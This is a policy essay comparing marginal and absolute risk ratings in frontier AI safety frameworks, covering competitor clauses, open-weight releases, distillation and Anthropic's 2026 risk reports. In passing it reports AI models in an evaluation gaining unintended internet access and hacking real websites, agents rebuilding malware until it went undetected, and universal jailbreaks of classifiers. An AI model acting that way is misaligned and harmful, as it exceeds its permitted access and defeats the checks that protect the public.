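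The builder can follow recognised technical standards, carry out an explicit risk analysis, or compare the new system with an existing one. The existing system must be of the same type, so a metro must be compared with a metro, and it must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The builder must also list every difference between the standards the older system followed and current good practice, and either address or justify each one. A builder cannot get permission to open just by matching a system whose safety level is unsatisfactory.

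STRMTG also rules out an argument that closely resembles the one for lowering an AI model's rating. A new tram line takes some people out of their cars, so its designers might want to use the road accidents it prevents to justify a less safe tram. For a particular line, they might even be right that fewer people would be hurt overall. STRMTG excludes prevented road accidents from the safety case because counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

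The baseline moves in both industries, but for opposite reasons. On the railways, a reference system must have a good record, and the builder has to allow for any improvement in standards since it opened, so the requirement rises as engineers learn more. A competitor clause in an AI policy applies when another developer's model is dangerous and poorly protected, so each less protected model that appears can lower the requirement.

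Google DeepMind's policy used to be a little closer to the railway rule. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the policy allowed the company to adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September 2025 the company had replaced this condition on the other models' records with the one about their weaker security. The old condition was not very demanding, since a model may be available for a year without causing a catastrophe only by luck. But it did at least require the reference models to look safe.

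Aviation and nuclear power have limits that do not depend on competitors. The American limit on catastrophic aircraft failures applies to a manufacturer no matter how many of its rivals' aircraft have crashed. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator could not get either figure changed by pointing to a more dangerous plant elsewhere.

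Supporters of competitor clauses can fairly reply that AI safeguards differ from airline maintenance. Good maintenance protects an airline's own passengers whatever other airlines do, while safeguards against misuse mostly protect third parties, and an attacker may be able to get around them by choosing another model. The transport examples therefore don't prove that a developer's safeguards prevent as much harm after an open release as before. They still show that a regulator can have good reason to forbid a comparison that is accurate in one case if allowing it would lower standards in all the later ones.

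### What California's law counts as existing information

California has written something close to a fixed baseline into law. *Senate Bill No. 53*, which the governor approved in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk".

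The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
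- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law exempts information in a model's output if the public can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". It defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Any open-weight model that rivals a frontier developer's would almost certainly be one. A developer can therefore leave the risk from dangerous information out of its assessment if a textbook already contains that information, but not merely because a downloadable AI model provides it.

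*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists the exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Even so, the exemption does not let developers count one another's models as existing sources.

This baseline leaves out AI models, but it can still change as new textbooks and scientific papers make more information exempt. Read literally, the exemption might even cover an open-weight model's answers once someone posts them on a public website, because a website is not a foundation model. An open release could then change the baseline indirectly.

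The exemption also covers only information. It does not cover a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, and it may not cover one that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed, if no public source offers comparable help. A developer could still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack if the attacker had equally good help available elsewhere. The law's definitions do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

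In practice, this affects what a company discloses rather than what safeguards it uses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could apparently weaken its safeguards after an open-weight release if its published framework allowed this. If it first had to make a material change to the framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. But it could not use the exemption to report that a catastrophic risk had disappeared just because another AI model provided the same information. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances.

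### Objections to a fixed baseline

The most obvious objection to a fixed 2023 baseline is that it is out of date. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a static standard ignores how threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. An attacker in 2026 chooses among the tools available in 2026, so a company that wants to know what its safeguards will prevent has to take those tools into account.

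That is a good reason not to use a fixed baseline to predict what an attacker will do, but it matters less for comparing models over time. Economists similarly measure growth using the prices of a base year, even though those prices are out of date.

Researchers already use baselines of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much the risk from attacks such as ransomware against a small business would grow if attackers went from no significant use of AI to full use. The paper calls the difference "marginal risk", although it measures the contribution of AI as a whole, not of one more model.

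A fixed baseline gets harder to measure against over time. An uplift trial needs people to do the task without the model, and many of the available volunteers have now spent years learning with AI. Taking away their chatbots during the trial does not make them comparable to novices in 2021. The web pages they search may also include AI-written text. A developer can compare new models with its old test results, but the tests may become too easy to reveal differences between models.

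The other main objection is cost. If a high rating automatically requires strong safeguards, a fixed baseline can force a company to keep paying for protections that prevent very little, as in the earlier example when every attacker uses the open-weight model. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that openly releasing a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Such a model could still look dangerous compared with what was available in 2023. Eventually almost every new model might get the same high rating, including small ones that add nothing to what people can already download. The rating would then do little to show which models need the most attention.

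A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the rating and the safeguards separate, as OpenAI's policy does. It would then have to defend any weaker safeguards openly as a trade-off between benefits and harms, and could not claim that its model had become less dangerous. More levels at the top of the scale would also help when too many models reach the same rating.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a competitive version of the same objection. A static standard could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with fewer safeguards, and companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Anthropic has argued that one developer's restraint can even backfire. These are serious reasons for a company to hesitate before taking on burdens its competitors don't share. But they don't change how much risk its model would add to the world as it was in 2023,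 so they bear on how to respond to a fixed-baseline rating, not on whether the rating is correct.

The Forum mentions a possible compromise in which developers commit to safety standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This could work much like the railway rule if the baseline were set by what careful developers do. The commitment would require almost nothing if the baseline also included open-weight models, since anyone can remove their refusals.

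A fixed baseline can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that ordering synthetic DNA became much cheaper and easier after 2023, while the screening of orders did not improve. The model's same instructions would then be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, because a later step had become easier. A rating still based on the laboratory supplies and defences of 2023 would understate the risk.

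## The case for raising the rating

A rating that uses 2023 as its baseline leaves out whatever has made attacks easier since then, and a powerful open-weight model may be the most important such change. A risk rating combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. The likelihood depends on the developer's own model, but also on how many people are capable of attempting an attack, what tools they have, and how much pressure defenders are under. An open-weight model without working safeguards can increase the likelihood through all three, which is an argument for raising the rating.

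### How an open release makes attacks more likely

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as described in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), breaks the likelihood of harm from new kinds of biological weapon into parts. Anthropic gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5–20% chance of use within a decade. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what those ranges give if there are ten such groups.

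With twenty groups, the risk would be twice as high even if Anthropic's models did not change. thezvi also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that groups would be more likely to try if they expected to succeed. If an open-weight model doubled the number of groups, each group's chance of trying, and its chance of succeeding, the risk would be eight times as high.

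Defences can also get worse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by publishing new ways to detect their tools, but this now delays the attackers much less. The group was using Claude, so Anthropic could cut off its access, but nobody could have done that if the group had been running a downloaded model.

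OpenAI concedes in its marginal-risk clause that a rival's poorly protected model could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm", and the argument for weaker safeguards also starts from this fact.

### Whether open weights help defenders as much

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

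Amodei's main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while building defenses against that weapon would take years even in the best case. He also thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because developers have little control over them after release. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine how dangerous they are.

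Anthropic, Amodei's company, has a commercial interest in this question. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denied. Companies that build products on free models also have a commercial interest.

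The benefits of open weights are real but hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits open weights with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools, but finds few studies of their economic impact. Most of the figures it cites come from open science and open-source software.

In the earlier hypothetical example, defenders would have to cut every attacker's chance of success by 72% to bring the expected number of attacks back down from 0.338 to 0.095 a year. Fixing a software flaw before anyone exploits it could do that for one kind of cyberattack. Developing a vaccine faster would reduce the harm from a biological attack but might not prevent the attack itself.

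### What would raise the developer's own contribution

The claim that total risk has risen is therefore fairly strong, at least for biology. It is harder to show that the developer's own model adds more risk than before. In the example, the developer's contribution falls from 0.045 attacks a year to 0.018, and it would rise only if something else changed.

The open release could draw in more attackers. If 60% of them still use the open model, the developer's contribution returns to 0.045 once there are 125 attackers instead of 50, because 50 attackers then do not use the open model, as many as there were in total before the release. If 90% used the open model, it would take 500 attackers, and if all of them did, no number would be enough.

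But people who become attackers because of the open model will probably use it. If all 75 newcomers did, total risk would rise to more than one attack a year, while the developer's contribution would stay at 0.018.

The two models may also help more together than either does alone. Of the 30 attackers who use the open model, 3 also get past the developer's safeguards. The original example assumed that having both models did not improve these 3 attackers' chance of success. If having both raised it from 1% to 1.9%, they would carry out another 0.027 attacks a year, and the developer's contribution would again be 0.045.

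That condition is hard to meet, because the second model would have to add as much as the first one did, and two similar models probably contain most of the same knowledge. Criminals do combine models, though. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played the invented people, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers to send, and a third model made the pictures. Each model was used for a different task, so the case is weaker evidence about combining two models that are equally good at the same dangerous task.

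The condition becomes much easier to meet if an attacker splits the work, using the open model for steps that the developer's model refuses and the developer's model for steps that look harmless, such as ordinary programming. Safeguards would hardly interfere with the harmless-looking requests. If all 30 users of the open model could get this help, their chance of success would only have to rise from 1% to 1.09% to meet the condition.

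| Change after the open release (invented example) | Before the change | Level at which the developer's contribution returns to 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers, of whom 60% still use the open model | 50 | 125 |
| Higher chance of success for the 3 attackers with both models | 1% | 1.9% |
| Higher chance of success if all 30 open-model users can split the work | 1% | 1.09% |
| Weaker defences, which raise every attacker's chance of success | 0.1% without AI, 1% with it | 0.25% without AI, 2.5% with it |

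Smaller changes can also combine to bring the contribution to 0.045, for example 75 attackers and a 1.4% chance of success for those who have both models. But these changes only return the contribution to its original value, which is still "low" on the invented scale. If only the number of attackers changed, it would take about 280 of them to reach "high".

### How a developer helps its open rival

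These calculations leave out the possibility that closed developers may have helped to produce the open model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists several ways it may speed up other companies. They can train their models on its models' outputs (distillation), obtain its methods through leaks, or work them out by studying its models. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. Anthropic says it may therefore be helping others build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, and calls this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions that risk is low.

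Distillation has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures for five Chinese developers in the company's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges between March and July, including 151 million by Alibaba. The original model's safeguards do not carry over in distillation, and Anthropic's research found that it can give a model dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

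The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals gained from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged DeepSeek's share of the February figures negligible. It found that Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. The best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from its own attempts, and another company's outputs can't replace that. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models, similarly finds that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning.

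Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates the benefit of distillation. Many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth of the leading companies' computing power, and Epoch AI thinks distillation probably makes up for only part of that gap. A developer that wants only a narrow ability can save much more, which matters here because risk ratings cover one kind of harm at a time. Both this estimate and the one by Interconnects came before Anthropic disclosed the much larger campaigns.

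Rivals also learn from seeing what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that with each generation, open models have taken half as long as before to match the first closed model on a set of benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that closed developers can also get ideas from studying open models.

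Competition can speed this up. A closed developer losing customers to cheaper open models has a reason to release a better model sooner, which its rivals can then distil. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Whether the developer can treat the rival as an outside event

Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months of the US frontier". If so, American models are part of the reason their open-weight competitors are so capable, and it is harder for Anthropic to treat those competitors as entirely the work of others. If the sceptics are right that distillation matters less, Anthropic has less responsibility for its rivals but also less reason to be alarmed about distillation.

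A risk rating estimates harm, so it should count the harm from this use of Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic forbids that use and tries to stop it, and most of the blame belongs to the companies that do it. Similarly, a quarry's insurer counts theft among the risks of storing explosives, even if the quarry would not be at fault.

Whether the developer should count the rival depends on the decision it is making. Nothing the developer does to its current model can undo the open model's release, so it makes sense to treat that release as given when working out what the current safeguards still prevent. Before releasing its next model, though, the developer can foresee that others will try to distil it and can still take steps against that.

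Otherwise the harm from distilled models may never appear in the developer's ratings. At launch, the developer counts only direct misuse of its own model. After the rival's release, it says its model adds little because attackers have an alternative. In the invented example, the open model adds 0.243 attacks a year. If distillation brought that model's release forward by three months, it would add 0.061 expected attacks, more than the developer's model adds directly in three years.

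The three months are invented, like the rest of the example, and a real developer would struggle to make a good estimate. Interconnects doubts that anyone can easily measure the effect of distillation as a gap in time. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. But this is a poor defence of distillation, because distillation by Chinese companies reduces that lead.

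### What a higher rating could achieve

The main objection to raising the rating is that it may lead the developer to strengthen its model's safeguards just when doing so helps least. Suppose the developer in the example improves its safeguards so that they stop 99% of attackers instead of 90%. Before the open release, this would have cut the expected number of attacks by 43%, from 0.095 to 0.054 a year. Afterwards, it would cut the number by less than 5%, from 0.338 to 0.322 a year.

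This objection is weaker if the number of attackers has grown. With 125 attackers split between the models in the same proportions, the original safeguards would prevent 0.405 attacks a year, the same number as before the open release.

Safeguards can also limit how capable the next open model becomes. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, before releasing GLM 5.3. Fable's safeguards made this harder, and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards would have achieved more if the other two models had also had strong ones.

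Anthropic's other defences against distillation are less certain. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company shortens the reasoning that users can see to make it less useful for training. In tests, this clearly reduced other models' gains in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

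A higher rating doesn't have to mean stronger safeguards on the same model, though. OpenAI's framework links its ratings to work outside the company. OpenAI plans to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence if a model is rated High in cybersecurity, and to public policy and pandemic preparedness if one is rated Critical in biology. Anthropic did something similar when it found that a new model was much better at hacking. It published the evidence, started Project Glasswing to help secure critical software, and delayed the general release.

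Measures like these can help whichever model an attacker uses. In the example, a defence that lowered every attacker's chance of success by 5% would prevent slightly more attacks than improving the developer's safeguards from 90% to 99%. Özcan and colleagues likewise want governments and public institutions to invest in preparedness as well as technical safeguards. A developer can also warn governments about what it has found. In his statement, Amodei asks them to restrict sales of powerful chips to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests.

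A company could do all this without raising its own model's rating, as long as it kept track of total risk and acted on it. Raising the rating could even mislead customers or regulators, who might think that the model had changed or that its safeguards had failed. Raising it makes more sense when the company has reason to think that attackers are combining its model with the open one, or that more attackers are trying to use its model.

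Firm evidence of the risk may come too late, so a company might raise the rating as a precaution. Anthropic has done this for a different danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic did so even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

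## Reporting both ratings, as Anthropic has done since 2026

A developer can report both marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic has done this since February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and began publishing regular risk reports. In principle, reporting both lets readers tell whether a low rating means that Anthropic's models are safe or only that other companies' models are just as dangerous. However, Anthropic's definition of absolute risk leaves out open-weight models without safeguards, and in February the two ratings were the same for both of the weapons threats it assessed.

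### Why Anthropic stopped making the promise alone

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. The main exception was a clause letting it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" by itself.

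Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint may achieve little. If a careful company paused to improve its safety measures while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic thinks this could make the world less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

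The argument depends on what the other companies would do. Anthropic's policy defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded are unavoidable, but this is less clear when other companies are still deciding what to build, because one company's pause might persuade another to pause too.

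In the earlier LessWrong example of three developers trying to build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.88 percentage points if one developer pauses and the other two carry on. If its pause persuades one of the others to pause too, the chance falls by 17.28 points, to 72%. A 20% chance of persuading one other developer would therefore double the expected benefit of pausing, to 5.76 points.

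The same example can also support Anthropic. It assumes a 90% chance of catastrophe if anyone succeeds. Suppose the pause meant less safety research, which raised that figure for the two remaining developers. At 93%, the pause would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, and above 93% it would raise the risk. Fairly small differences in how rivals respond, or in how much the company's safety research helps, can therefore change the case for pausing alone. Nobody has good measurements of either effect.

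Anthropic also affects how fast its rivals move. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies push harder when they are behind, and that Anthropic's lead is clearly having this effect on OpenAI. If he is right, a pause by Anthropic might slow the others down somewhat, even if none of them paused.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that staying at the frontier lets it work out how to make safety practices affordable, so that other developers can adopt them and governments can require them. It also thinks that building leading models gives it more credibility with policymakers. thezvi grants that several of these benefits are real, but doubts that Anthropic can judge objectively whether they outweigh the risks.

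This argument is about whether to pause development. It is a much weaker reason to remove safeguards from a model already on sale, because a company can usually keep screening for misuse without giving up its place at the frontier.

### What Anthropic plans to do regardless

The new policy mostly reflects that difference. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards, with no exception for cases where a rival lacks them. It also expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its own recommendation for the industry. Under that recommendation, a developer should be able to make a strong case that using or stealing its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

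For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses of its models. It will also identify the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them early.

The gap between the two lists is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models be able to show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Its own plans are less demanding:

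- research projects on unconventional ways to protect its models
- logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- published risk reports, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks, but does not guarantee how safe such advanced models will be. thezvi thinks the plans would not be enough even if Anthropic completed all of them, because protecting a model from thieves does not stop its owners from gaining too much power or the model from escaping control.

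Many of the plans come from a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a set of public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that it had met two of these goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic can also change a safeguard after describing it in a risk report, as long as it reports noteworthy changes and makes "a strong attempt" to avoid significantly increasing risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. This could be consistent with the policy if the remaining classifiers were still as robust as the ones Anthropic first introduced. An open-weight release would not by itself be a reason to make them less robust than that.

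### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy adds three promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is automating the research. As of August 2026, Anthropic did not think it had such a model.

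| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Effect of an open-weight developer close to matching Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | The promise no longer applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead |
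| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if needed | The promise applies only if the open-weight developer can make this argument too |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | None |

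A single open-weight developer could therefore release Anthropic from both promises to delay. That developer would have great difficulty arguing that it had contained catastrophic risk if anyone could download its model and remove the safeguards. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, as version 3.1 of its policy made explicit in April, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. But it has not promised to pause when a rival is both close behind and careless, the situation that led it to rewrite the policy.

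The promises had no effect in August, when OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over its hacking abilities. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing its development broadly, although it had no plans to release its strongest internal model, Model 2. An analyst told Axios it would be notable if every leading company except the one in the lead slowed down. Anthropic broke no promise, because it did not consider Model 2 highly capable. But its policy was designed for a world in which rivals refuse to slow down, and did not require Anthropic to respond when one of them slowed.

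### When a marginal argument needs extra approval

The policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic analyses the residual risk from each threat, then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

It has to do more if it judges that the absolute risk from "AI systems such as ours" is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. In that case, the report must include four further analyses:

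1. **Competitive landscape:** how the capabilities and safeguards of Anthropic's current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors.
2. **Role in the risk assessment:** how these comparisons affected Anthropic's conclusions.
3. **Benefits:** what good, if any, comes from keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier.
4. **Advocacy:** what Anthropic has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

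The last of these is a good idea, because a company that cites other developers' carelessness to justify its own decisions should have to show that it has tried to address that carelessness.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. If an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

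This is a real check, but the policy does not define "high" or specify what counts as a major role. The two executives who want to go ahead would probably also be the first to judge whether they need anyone else's approval.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The revisions mostly concerned capability thresholds, external review and the sharing of reports, and the company's log lists no changes to the rules on marginal risk. Version 3.4, effective July 8, was in force when Anthropic published its August report.

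### The world that Anthropic's "absolute" rating describes

In the February report, Anthropic uses "marginal" in the usual sense but defines absolute risk as the level that would exist across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

Absolute risk describes an imaginary world in which every developer acts as Anthropic does. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so nobody in that world publishes the weights of a dangerous model. When a rival does so in the real world, the danger grows, but neither of Anthropic's ratings rises. Its absolute risk stays the same, and its marginal risk usually falls.

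In the invented example of 50 attackers, the second developer could instead have kept its model closed and protected it as well as the first developer did. If every attacker tried both models and each set of safeguards independently stopped 90% of them, 19% would get help from at least one model. Together, the two models would add about 0.086 attacks a year, compared with 0.288 in the original example, where the second model is open and unprotected.

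| Measure after the open release (invented example) | Attacks per year | Rating on the invented scale |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk of the developer's model | 0.018 | Very low |
| Absolute risk by Anthropic's February definition, with two developers | 0.086 | Low |
| Total risk | 0.338 | High |

A company using the February definition could accurately report both ratings as low or very low even if the total risk was high. It would also not have to write the four extra analyses, which are required only if the absolute risk is high.

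The definition is useful for testing whether Anthropic's practices would be good enough if everyone copied them, which matters for a company that wants others to do so. It also shows that many well-protected models can be dangerous together, which marginal risk does not show. If the example had three such developers instead of two, the models would add 0.122 attacks a year, and the rating would be "high".

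The policy's wording is more ambiguous. It refers to the risk "being imposed industry-wide by AI systems such as ours", which seems to describe the real world rather than a hypothetical one. "Systems such as ours" could mean equally capable systems, including open-weight models, or only those with similar safeguards. Anthropic could resolve this by reporting the actual total risk as a third measure.

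### The February ratings for weapons

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It gave both as ratings of marginal risk and added that it believed they also held for absolute risk. It did not mention open-weight models in the public text of either assessment.

The rating for known weapons depended on safeguards. In a trial with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude without its safeguards scored 63%. All the participants still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, and said it was highly uncertain how much its best models would help a real attacker.

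Anthropic relied instead on its classifiers. Since introducing improved ones in May 2025, it had not learned of any public "universal jailbreak", a technique that bypasses them on almost any dangerous question. Outside testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had taken longer to fix these than it had hoped.

The rating for new weapons depended on what the model could not do. Biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, and these contained 5.6 critical failures on average. Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 or more enough to rule out the level of ability it was testing for. Expert testers found that Opus 4.6 made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new biological ideas.

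Neither argument depends on what other developers have released, which explains why the two ratings agree. If the risk would be very low even with a whole industry of similar companies, one company's share of that risk must normally be very low too. The February report therefore did not test how Anthropic would handle two ratings that differed.

Anthropic could have made a marginal argument. It noted that publicly known jailbreaks work on most AI models that lack classifiers like its own, so an attacker could probably get persistent help from a model of their choice. It used this to explain why it needed classifiers, not to argue that its own model added less risk.

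Open-weight models could also weaken the argument about known weapons. Anthropic expects an attacker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly. But an attacker who gets most of this help from a downloaded model might need Claude only for the few questions that model can't answer, which would make a brief jailbreak much more useful. Anthropic acknowledges that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave significant help, and thezvi thinks one short conversation might be enough for an attacker with only one remaining obstacle.

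### What moved the ratings in August

According to thezvi, the August report again covers both absolute and marginal risk. Several ratings rose, but neither thezvi nor The Next Web attributes any of the increases to a rival's release of a comparable model.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
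| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The rating for known weapons changed because Anthropic mistakenly left its human feedback platforms without filters. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access during the eleven months before Anthropic fixed the problem. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time.

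Anthropic later searched all 133 million exchanges with another model and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Separately, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers.

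Failures like these should affect Anthropic's absolute rating more than its marginal one. If every developer had similar practices, they might all have a similar gap, and an attacker could try to get hired by each company's contractors in turn. Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems.

Other companies' models may have influenced the misalignment rating through cybersecurity incidents, rather than by giving attackers an alternative. The Next Web connects the rating's increase with incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. thezvi describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI's problems prompted it to review its records.

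A rival's dangerous model can therefore be a reason to raise a developer's risk rating, if the developer's own model might behave the same way. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, citing the same uncertainty.

Anthropic had become less able to measure how well its models could automate research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. On a newer test, which asks a model to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

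The rating for new weapons stayed "low", but Anthropic changed the threshold, which a reader comparing only the two ratings would miss. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to develop such weapons, and Anthropic concluded that its models could not. In May it changed the threshold to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might well have crossed the February threshold.

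### Who checks the ratings

Anthropic has not published definitions of "low" or "very low", so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has applied the labels correctly. thezvi is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He also finds it odd that the reports do not treat cyberattacks as a main threat. The omission means readers cannot use the reports to compare Anthropic's marginal and absolute risk in hacking, where open-weight models may be most useful to attackers.

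METR (2026) reviewed the February chapter on automated research using unpublished material from Anthropic. It concluded that the chapter did not adequately support the "very low" rating and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument. The chapter was about five pages long, compared with 45 for the one on sabotage.

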